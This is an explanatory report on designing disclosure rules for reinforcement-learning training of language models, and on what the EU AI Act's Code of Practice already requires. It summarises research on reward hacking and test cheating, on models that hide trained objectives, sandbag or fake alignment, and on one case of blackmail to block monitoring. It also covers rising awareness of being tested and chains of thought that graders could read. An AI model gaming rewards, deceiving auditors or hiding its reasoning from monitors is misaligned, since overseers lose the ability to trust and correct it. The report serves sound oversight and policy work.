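# Designing reporting requirements for reinforcement learning training: rewards, environments, episode lengths and computing power

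## What reinforcement learning training consists of

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of training in which an AI model acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it to teach a model to do tasks such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet. The European Union and California already require developers of the most powerful models to document parts of how they build and test them. A reporting requirement for RL covers the scores, practice settings, task lengths and computing power used in this stage of training.

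### Before reinforcement learning

A language model is a very large network of numbers, called weights, that predicts how a text continues. The developer sets the weights in stages, and the first is pre-training. Software feeds the network text from websites, books and program code, has it predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more likely. Next-token prediction remains the standard objective at this stage, according to *RLP* (2025), a paper that proposes adding rewards to it. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it pre-trained the larger of its two newest language models on 30 trillion tokens.

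The text itself contains the right answer to every prediction, so nobody has to decide what counts as good work. In RL somebody does.

The essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of pre-training to 2018–2023, when much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pre-training. It describes a shift since then towards taking a pre-trained model and training it further with large amounts of RL. Between pre-training and RL, some developers add a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples. Xiaomi does this, and so does Cursor, the company behind a widely used code editor, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

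### One step of reinforcement learning

Developers build one common kind of coding task from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public software projects. For each bug, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, they restore the project to its state before the fix and keep a set of tests that fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. The model gets a description of the bug and a working copy of the project, but not the tests.

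An RL step begins when the training software draws tasks from a collection whose contents and proportions the developer chooses. Coding made up 68% of Xiaomi's tasks, aesthetic design 13%, general tool use 12% and cybersecurity 4%, while the other 3% trained the model to follow its context. Cursor trained only on coding, and its software drew harder problems more often later in training.

The model then works on the task. It reads files, runs commands, checks the results, edits the code and eventually stops. The text and actions it generates form a rollout. Because a model's output is partly random, the software can have it attempt the same task many times. Xiaomi collected 16 rollouts per task.

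Next, a grader scores each rollout. In the coding task the grader is a program that runs the hidden tests on the finished code and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

Last comes the change to the weights. Xiaomi's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the rollouts of one task with each other:

advantage = score of this rollout − average score of its group

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The software adjusts the weights to make the words and actions in passing rollouts more probable and those in failing rollouts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Each rollout gets a single advantage, so unnecessary steps in a passing rollout also become more probable unless the developer adds a correction. If all 16 rollouts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage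 is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Xiaomi's software discards such groups.

The next step starts from the updated weights. At Xiaomi, a single step used 1,568 tasks, which produced about 25,000 rollouts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. The whole RL stage for the larger model cost $2.6 million. Producing rollouts accounted for 43.8% of that, updating the weights for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%, so a reporting rule that counted only weight updates would miss more than half the cost.

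### Where the score comes from

A reward source is whatever produces the score. The term is broader than "grader", which covers programs and AI models that assign scores, because it also includes people who rate answers. In the coding task, the reward source is the set of hidden tests. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes two other common sources. One is a model trained on pairs of answers that people have compared, which predicts what people would prefer. The other is a rule that checks an answer against a reference, such as the correct result of a sum.

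One training run can draw on many sources of reward at once. In training MiMo, Xiaomi wrote checklists for office tasks. A program checked the items with a definite answer, such as a value in a database, and an earlier version of MiMo judged the rest. For website design, AI graders looked at a group of finished pages and rewarded the better ones. Developers also add small rewards and penalties for the model's working habits. Cursor penalised its model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, and added further rewards during the run when it saw new habits, such as writing long trains of thought into code comments.

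The model is scored on what it does in an environment, meaning the task, the tools and the simulated setting in which it acts during training. In the coding task, the environment is the copy of the software project, with its files and command line. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell environments, give the example of a replica of the Airbnb website, in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates and a grader checks the answer. They also warn that some people in the industry call a single container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a whole collection. Two developers could therefore train on the same material and count very different numbers of environments.

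The hidden tests are an outcome-based reward, because the score depends on the end result of the work. A process-based reward scores the steps themselves, without waiting for their result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares the two on school mathematics. The outcome-based feedback was a check of the final number alone, and the process-based feedback was either worked solutions written by people or human judgements of whether each line of reasoning was correct. Many real rewards mix the two. On some coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) by a score for the quality of the solution and another for the way of working. A passing rollout with 0.8 for the solution and 0.5 for the way of working receives 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A failing rollout receives 0, whatever its other scores.

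### Reward hacking

A reward hack is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the developer intended. Suppose the task is to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the tests check 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. If the model finds or guesses those four years, it can write code that stores the four right answers and returns "no" for every other year. This code would pass the tests but wrongly report that 2028 is not a leap year.

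A hack does more harm in training than one bad answer would, because the last part of the step reinforces it exactly as it would a real solution, as *Coding or Cheating?* points out. If one of the 4 passing rollouts in the earlier group was a hack, it would get the same +0.75 as the three real repairs. Xiaomi has an AI grader look for one kind of hack, dependence on a leaked or outside answer, and reset the score of confirmed cases to zero. In this group, that would lower the average from 0.25 to about 0.19 and give the hack −0.19 instead of +0.75. This only helps with hacks that the grader recognises. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one of them said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

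### Episodes and horizons

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. In the coding task, it runs from the bug report until the model submits its repair or hits a limit. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, give the textbook definition, in which each episode ends in a "terminal state". An episode can contain more text than a model can take in at once. When Cursor's model runs out of room, it writes a summary and continues from that. It does this several times on hard problems, and the final score applies to everything in the chain, including the summaries.

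Where an episode ends is partly a design choice. In one set-up, Uesato and colleagues treated each line of a mathematical solution as a separate episode, so a single problem could contain up to 15 episodes.

The training horizon is how far ahead the consequences of an action can still affect the reward for it. The usual theory expresses this with a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. An action's value is the sum

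r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the horizon is a single step. In the training that Xiaomi and Cursor describe, one final score reaches back over everything the model wrote, so the horizon is as long as the episode.

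The episode length and the horizon can differ. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a two-step task in which it wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary RL, the reward for the code also counted towards how the model had written the tests, so it could get more reward by writing very easy tests, a reward hack spread over two steps. In the alternative, the reward for writing tests did not depend on how the code later performed, which shortened the horizon to one step while the episode still had two. A form that recorded only episode length would not distinguish the two cases.

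The word "episode" has more than one meaning. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether models might fake good behaviour during training, uses it for roughly the period within which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions, which is close to what training horizon means here. The study notes that others would call a game of chess an episode whether or not it fits that definition. A rule that uses the word must define it, and how developers should measure the horizon is a separate question.

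### How much of the training is reinforcement learning

The RL compute share is the fraction of all training computation that the developer spent on reinforcement learning, and it varies widely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 100,000 hours of processor time on RL for its model R1-Zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts this at 3.75% of the computation for pre-training, or about 3.6% of the two stages combined. Cursor, by contrast, announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had spent more computation after pre-training than went into pre-training the underlying model, and credited a twentyfold increase in RL. The RL share is probably more than half, but the announcement does not establish this because it does not separate RL from the other computation after pre-training. Such differences in what developers count make it hard to write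 a rule for reporting computation.

Model M is an imaginary model used in worked examples. Training it took 6.0×10²⁶ arithmetic operations, of which 2.4×10²⁶ were for RL, so its RL compute share is 40%.

### Why outsiders ask

Developers choose nearly everything described above, such as making coding two thirds of the tasks, penalizing an unfinished to-do list, and applying the final score to every action, starting with the first. These choices affect how a model behaves, but the finished product does not show them. A customer of a coding assistant sees its answers, and even someone who downloads a model's weights gets a file of numbers with no list of rewards. The public knows about Cursor's to-do penalty because Cursor chose to write about it, and another developer with a similar or stranger penalty is free not to disclose it.

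Asking people in the industry reveals little more. Barber and Denain describe the trade in environments as largely hidden from outsiders, and they list keeping training priorities confidential among the reasons AI companies build environments in-house. Often only the AI developer knows how a purchased environment is used, because the seller cannot tell. When the interviewers asked one founder whether customers used the company's environments for RL or to produce examples for imitation, the founder replied that this "would be pretty hard to answer".

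## What an auditor of training objectives needs to know

The first step in designing a reporting rule is to decide what its reader should know at the end. The reader here is an auditor, someone outside the training team who investigates what a model has learned to pursue and whether this matches the developer's intentions. An auditor needs answers to five questions:

- What did the developer reward the model for?
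- Over what horizon did the rewards reach?
- How much of the training was reinforcement learning?
- What went wrong along the way?
- What changed since the previous model?

Even complete answers do not settle what the model learned, because the habit a reward produces can differ from the behavior it was meant to encourage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right, which looked the same as coin-collecting on the training levels. An auditor who knows where the coin was in training can test for this by moving it.

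### Searching for a planted objective

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested whether auditors can find a deliberately hidden objective. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model about supposed flaws in the reward models that score chatbots' answers. They trained it to exploit some of these flaws and then to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who knew nothing about this training had to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

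This evidence comes from one model and four teams, and a single team can fail for many reasons. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success does not show that the weights alone would have been enough.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, including constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible coding tasks. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could chat with a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool.

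The agent's success rate depended heavily on how a model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had gone through the milder of two kinds of secrecy training. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had gone through the harsher kind. On this second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor therefore needs to know how a model was trained to judge how far to trust a clean result.

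A report can also help an auditor decide what to look for. In the models that cheated on coding tasks, a tool that reads a model's internal activity found features related to programming contests, but the auditing agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy. If a developer reports that a model practised on coding tasks with exploitable tests, the auditor has a hypothesis from the start. Their models may also be easier to audit than real ones, since the behaviours came from short, narrow extra training.

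Other auditors have done no better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners could not reliably distinguish models that deliberately underperformed on tests from harmless ones.

Even developers, who have full access to their own models, can need training records to explain the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No failing test pointed to a cause. The company eventually noticed that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. It then compared outputs from RL training and found that the reward for this personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

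OpenAI had applied that reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to ordinary answers. OpenAI then used some of the text that models wrote in training as examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 began training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. An auditor of GPT-5.5 would have needed to know about the earlier models as well as the current rewards.

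### When cheating in training spreads

The goblin habit is harmless, but more serious habits can spread in a similar way. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes models trained on coding environments with known loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding tests, where they sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with the aims of their training. The most reliable remedy was to add a sentence to the training instructions saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The models still cheated, but the cheating did not lead to wider misbehaviour.

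Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this in *Shallow Beliefs* using Llama 3.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems to require wrong answers and gave the model hints about two ways to cheat, one of which was to end the program before any test could run. By the end, the runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misbehaviour scores, measured in situations such as one where the model could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, rose as the cheating set in. Scores did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. As before, telling the model that cheating was acceptable kept the scores low.

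Jose and Stastny then tried applying the remedy before RL, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model afterwards spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, against 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. An auditor who interviewed this model would have got the wrong impression. A report should therefore include the instructions used during RL and the training that came before it.

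These experiments are artificial, since the researchers told the models how to cheat and let them succeed almost every time. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from the remedy. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that successful reward hacking remained very rare in the part of RL training they studied for o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They also ran some of Anthropic's tests for wider misbehaviour and found none. How often a model cheated successfully is therefore one of the most useful numbers a developer could report.

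Finished models can also cheat on tasks unlike those they practised. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one version from before RL and one from after. In one of its eight settings, the model must summarise a set of articles, but the file for one article is empty, and the model cheats if it invents a summary that will pass the automatic check. The later version cheated more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks, which is consistent with much of the training having been in coding. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

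### Awareness of tests

Anyone who tests a finished model assumes that it behaves in tests as it would in use. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a result that weakens this assumption. During a stretch of RL meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training, they tested whether it would misbehave and counted how often its written reasoning mentioned that this looked like such a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that the training tasks included no such tests, and that the rate stayed at zero on tests of ability. They also report that in many of the tests for misbehaviour, the model misbehaved more often as the run went on or stayed at a similarly high rate.

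Later training can remove evidence of earlier misbehavior. In one test, the model records measurements that exceed a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. At the end of that stretch of RL, o3 reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9% of attempts and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released version, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet say whether the model had come to behave well for the right reasons or had merely stopped writing down the wrong ones. A tester who has only the released version sees the 0.7% and has no reason to ask about the model's behavior earlier in training.

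Because a model can act on a belief without stating it, Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour instead. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In the documents for copy A, graders reward one style of Python code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The documents for copy B reverse these preferences. The measure, which they call the grader gap, is

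grader gap = share of copy A's answers in the first style − share of copy B's answers in the first style

If copy A uses the first style in 70% of its answers and copy B in 40%, the gap is 30 points, and the model is favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in the RL run. The gap grew during training, while the gaps in similar comparisons between other authorities stayed near zero. Late in the run, the model's honesty in two tests also depended much more on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty. To check the method, they tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

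Models may start to recognize tests before RL. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test questions from real users' messages by reading the internal activity of six open models. For the Olmo family, whose developer publishes a version from each stage of training, the distinction was already present after pre-training, became clearer with supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that. In the larger Olmo model's written answers, however, signs of awareness kept increasing. The share of answers with at least a weak sign was 0.9% after pre-training, 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% after the last stage, which includes RL. An auditor who receives results only from the start and end of training cannot tell which stage caused the change.

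### Do horizon and reward type predict goals?

Theory links long horizons to goal-directed behaviour. When a reward at the end of a long task reinforces every earlier action, training favours any plan that leads to the reward, including plans the developer never considered. *MONA* gives a small example in a two-step coding task. Limiting the horizon during training is an attempt to prevent this.

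There is little direct evidence from larger models. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained at horizon settings from 4K to 16K. Agents trained with longer horizons kept working for longer, which helped on tasks that required recovery from mistakes and hurt on tasks that a shorter horizon already solved. On one simple task, the 8K model succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while the 16K model succeeded in 3 of 8 and took nearly twice as many steps. In some failures, the 16K model wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the program while fixing it. The samples are small, and persistence is not the same as having a goal. The o3 studies come closer to measuring goals, but each follows a single model whose skills and amount of RL training increased together, so they cannot isolate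 the effect of the horizon.

Episode length is also harder to report than it sounds because, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, it depends partly on when the model stops writing. A developer that reports only the maximum length reveals little about how long the episodes were.

The comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gives little evidence about how reward type affects cheating, because all four RL-trained models learned at least partly from automatically checked answers. It shows more cheating after this kind of training, but it does not show how much less there would be with process-based rewards.

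*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a LessWrong post, questions whether the published o3 transcripts show the model reasoning about its graders at all. Even if they do, that reasoning may not reveal a goal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that they could not tell from the model's reasoning why it misbehaved. There is fairly good evidence, at least for coding, that RL with exploitable rewards increases cheating, but only weak evidence that a long horizon by itself makes a model pursue goals. The latter will stay weak while developers don't disclose their horizons, because nobody else can compare horizons with behaviour across many models.

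### Regulating recipes or results

This uncertainty supports the main objection to such reporting rules, that regulators should test what a model can do and how it behaves, and not regulate how it was trained. A model harms people through its behaviour, whatever its rewards were. Training methods change quickly, so a rule about today's graders may fit next year's models badly. Details of training are also valuable to competitors. And officials have no established way to work out a model's level of risk from the fact that it trained on day-long tasks. The *AuditBench* results also offer the objection some support, since the best tools there worked through prompts and replies and needed no access to the model's internals.

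The first problem with relying on tests alone is that testers do not always trust them. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being evaluated. They also find that this awareness starts before RL, which weakens the case for blaming RL but makes the problem for testers more general. Højmark and colleagues add that a model that aims to please its grader may score well on alignment tests. They recommend auditing versions of the model from partway through training, which an outsider can do only if the developer keeps those versions and discloses that they exist.

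Tests can also miss a fault that training records reveal. OpenAI found that some graders in its RL training had been able to read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a grader marks down reasoning that mentions a bad intention, the model may learn to leave the intention out. OpenAI discovered the error when it built software to search its past training runs. Its account, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, reports no clear loss in how well people can monitor the reasoning, but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed about 8% of chains of thought and affected three models. That mistake went unnoticed for a long time, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

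In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer used such an account to describe how harm could have escaped OpenAI's checks, though the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model's reasoning mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases, the model could learn to stop mentioning it, and OpenAI's general measure of monitoring would not change.

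Whether so few episodes could have this effect depends on the total amount of RL, which OpenAI left out as commercially sensitive. The reviewer guessed that it was enormous. The review also overstates the affected share tenfold, giving 1.5 in 10,000 when 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. This weakens its argument, though the argument is still possible. An auditor would need the total as well as the percentage to calculate how much computing power was involved. For Model M, which used 2.4×10²⁶ operations of RL, 1.5% of episodes would amount to 3.6×10²⁴ operations if all episodes used about the same amount.

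The same review warns that outsiders could pay too much attention to this one mistake when other parts of training, such as learning from the outputs of earlier models, may matter more. A rule with a long list of forbidden training practices would encourage this. A rule that only asks for information is less likely to, because developers remain free to choose their rewards and auditors can look for whatever proves important. The objection is therefore strong against legal limits on horizons or reward types, which the evidence cannot yet justify, but much weaker against a duty to report in addition to testing. The remaining drawback of reporting is mostly the loss of secrecy, which depends on who receives the report.

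### The facts to ask for

| Question | Fact the auditor needs | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer reward the model for? | Every reward source and what it scores, including small rewards for style | Suggests which habits to look for |
| | What each grader could see: the result, the actions or the written reasoning | Shows whether the model had a reason to hide its reasoning |
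| | Any training instructions that allowed or forbade exploiting the tests | Helps to judge whether cheating could spread |
| Over what horizon did the rewards reach? | The range of episode lengths that occurred, and the limit | Shows how long the tasks really were |
| | How far back a reward counts towards earlier actions | Separates long tasks from long horizons |
| How much of the training was RL? | Total RL computation, and its share of all training computation | Gives the scale of any fault |
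| | The share of episodes that used each reward source | Shows which rewards had the most influence |
| What went wrong? | How often the model cheated successfully, how the developer looked for this, and what it did about it | Points to loopholes to test |
| | Errors in the training set-up, the number of episodes affected, and the date of discovery | Reveals faults that tests of the finished model can miss |
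| | Results of behaviour tests on versions saved before, during and after RL | Shows problems that later training may have hidden |
| What changed since the previous model? | Reward sources and environments that the developer added, removed or altered | Helps to explain a change in behaviour |
| | Training text that earlier models wrote, and the known faults of those models | Traces habits that one model passed to the next |

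## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice already ask

Two articles of the EU AI Act bear on how companies train large models. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to document them. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced of these models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk" because their abilities could do harm on a large scale. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers.

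A Code of Practice turns the two articles into specific commitments. Companies can sign it or comply in another way, and most providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Two of its chapters cover training. The Transparency chapter commits signatories to keeping a Model Documentation Form, with an exemption for some freely licensed models. The Safety and Security chapter commits signatories with the most advanced models to sending the AI Office a Model Report.

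### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) presents the *Model Documentation Form* as a way to collect in one place what Article 53 requires. A provider has the information ready when it releases a model in the EU, updates it when the facts change, and keeps old versions until ten years after the release. Crosses beside each item show who may receive it. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, get their items without asking, but the AI Office and national authorities get theirs only when the AI Office requests them.

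The items closest to RL are these:

| Item | What the provider enters | Recommended length | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design specifications of the training process | Main stages, methods, key choices, assumptions, and what the model is "designed to optimise for" | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Decision rationale | How and why the provider made the key choices | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
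| How data was obtained and selected | Sources, annotation, and any models used to generate synthetic data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Scope and main characteristics | Subject areas, languages and types of data | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Training time | Days of training and days of hardware use for the AI Office; a broad range for national authorities | None | AI Office, national authorities |
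| Amount of computation used for training | One total, to two significant figures for the AI Office; its order of magnitude for national authorities | None | AI Office, national authorities |

A provider would describe its RL in the first two items. Neither item goes to downstream providers, so a company that builds a coding assistant on Model M does not learn from the Form how the developer rewarded the model. The company may request further information it needs to understand the model's limitations, but the developer can protect its trade secrets.

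The words "designed to optimise for" come closest to a question about rewards. They can refer to the qualities the developer wants, such as helpfulness, or to the quantity that the training software increases, such as the share of rollouts that pass the hidden tests. Reward hacking happens when training increases that quantity without producing the qualities the developer wants.

The Form's example mixes both meanings. For pre-training, it gives the exact quantity, the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. It describes the later stage only as post-training "on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", meaning ten passes through the data, to align the model with human values and make it more useful. The example includes no environment, no tools and no task longer than one answer. The phrase "reinforcement learning" does not appear in the Form.

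An official who wanted more detail could fairly argue from the first half of the example that a provider should describe its rewards as exactly as its loss. The provider could reply that, judging by the second half, much less detail is enough for the Form.

### An entry for Model M

The developer of Model M could fill in "Design specifications of the training process" like this:

> Model M is a transformer language model. We trained it in three stages, all using gradient-based optimisation. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in a large corpus of text and code, using the cross-entropy loss. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate high-quality example responses. In the final stage, we used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, coding and use of tools, and to align it with human preferences and our usage policies. Rewards came from automated checks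 and learned models of quality. We designed the model to optimise for accurate, helpful and safe responses. We set the learning rate, the batch size and the length of each stage through smaller experiments. We assumed that skill on the training tasks would carry over to similar tasks in use.

This covers everything in the field's description: stages, methods, key choices, assumptions, an aim and the relevance of some parameters. It is longer than the official example and mentions RL, which the example does not.

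An auditor would learn almost nothing from this entry. "Automated checks" could be sound tests or tests that the model passed by cheating in a third of its attempts. "Learned models of quality" could include one that favours goblins, as OpenAI's did, or one that penalises what the model writes in its chain of thought. The entry would be the same whether the longest episode lasted one minute or two days, and whether a reward was credited to the whole episode or to one step. Under "Decision rationale", the developer could write only that it chose RL because RL raised scores on internal coding tests more than further fine-tuning did.

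None of this is false. The Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading reply, but it would struggle to call the entry incomplete when the field is for "a general description". If the developer divided the recommended 400 words in proportion to computation, RL would get 160, too few for Xiaomi's published account of its task mix, checklists, reward formula and cheating detector.

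Companies give a fuller answer on the Form in one unusual case. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model documents only its modification. If a company such as Cursor came under this rule, most of its 400 words would describe RL, because its modification was mostly RL.

### What the data and computation items add

The Form's items on data do not settle whether an environment, the rollouts or neither counts as training data. A developer that bought replica websites for its model to practise on could tick the box for private datasets from third parties and describe the websites under "How data was obtained and selected". But the Form's examples of data are tokens, documents, images and hours of video, whereas in an environment the model produces its own text. Two developers with the same practice material could therefore give quite different but defensible answers.

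Under the same item, a provider names the models it used to generate synthetic data, which an auditor needs to know. If text written by an earlier model went into the training, as it did with OpenAI's goblins, the Form should include that, but it would not include the fact that the earlier model had a known fault.

The computation item does not show the RL share. Model M's developer would report 6.0×10²⁶ operations to the AI Office, after applying any counting rules the Commission has set. The developer of a second model with the same total but an RL share of 3.6%, the figure for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, would report the same number, although the second model's RL took about 2.2×10²⁵ operations and Model M's took eleven times as many. The training-time item doesn't show the RL share either, because the provider decides which period to measure.

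A request for items from the Form must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what is "strictly necessary" for the AI Office's tasks at that moment. The AI Office therefore needs a reason before it can read how a company trained a model, but it would often find that reason in the description of the training.

### The Model Report

The Model Report avoids this difficulty because the provider sends it without waiting for a request. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the report's contents in numbered measures, several of which relate to training.

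Measure 7.1(1) covers "how the model has been developed, including its training method and data", and how these differ from the provider's other models on the market. It is the only measure on the Model Report that directly covers the training method of the finished model. The description need only be "high-level", a term the Code does not define. For Model M, a sentence such as "Model M received more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, on longer coding and office tasks" would probably be enough. That is still better than the Form's entry, because the comparison shows an auditor what changed.

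Measure 7.1(4) also asks the provider for its specification of how it intends the model to behave, including the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. This tells an auditor what behavior the provider intended, but not what the training rewarded. Measure 7.1(2) asks the provider to describe how it uses the model to develop or evaluate other models. If Model M graded the rollouts of a later model, that fact would belong in Model M's report. The measure doesn't ask for it in the later model's report, where an auditor investigating that model's rewards would look.

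Measure 7.3 mostly covers testing. The provider hands over all evaluation results relevant to systemic risks, along with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This does not include samples from training. Under the Code, signatories also run lighter tests during development, at trigger points they choose, such as an amount of training computation or a stage of development. A provider that set a trigger in the middle of its RL run would have the kind of results that showed how o3's behaviour changed, but a provider could follow the Code without setting one there.

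Under Measure 7.3(4), the provider gives a high-level description of the "techniques and assets" it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, and of how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies. A plan to double the amount of RL, or to buy a large collection of environments with day-long tasks, fits this wording well. The Code's recitals allow for plans to change, so the AI Office cannot treat a departure from the plan as a breach.

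Under Measure 7.5, the report contains whatever the AI Office needs to understand material changes in the risk landscape. The examples include a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read, and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. A provider might have to report a sudden gain in ability from much longer episodes. An accident like OpenAI's, in which graders read the chains of thought, is less certain to be reported, because a provider that found no clear harm could decide that nothing material had changed.

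Under Measure 7.6, a provider updates the report when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code gives "further post-training" as an example of a change that could cause this. The provider must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Providers of the most capable models also send an update every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model counts as no riskier than an earlier one. Each update includes a log of changes to the report, but the Code does not provide for a log of changes to the training.

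The Model Report's strength is that, under Measure 7.7, the AI Office receives it by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the provider sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes, and can leave the description of the training method for the full report.

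Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how products incorporate it, the evaluations and the safety mitigations, in case the AI Office requests them. The list does not include the training method. Detailed documents therefore supplement the Model Report's summaries of architecture and evaluations, but the only further detail on training is the 400 words in the Form.

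The Code's examples of safety mitigations include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, so a provider must be able to describe in detail any RL it used for this purpose. This requirement does not cover RL meant to improve the model's abilities, although o3's growing awareness of tests and the cheating in Anthropic's experiments both arose during that kind of RL.

An incident could also require a provider to disclose information about its rewards. When a model contributes to serious harm, Measure 9.2 requires a root cause analysis that covers the factors behind the model's outputs. If a provider traced an attack to a reward that had encouraged break-ins, it would have to report this. The provider can leave the analysis out of the initial report, which is due within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but must include it in the final report, which is due 60 days after the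 provider has resolved the incident.

### Long-horizon planning as a listed risk source

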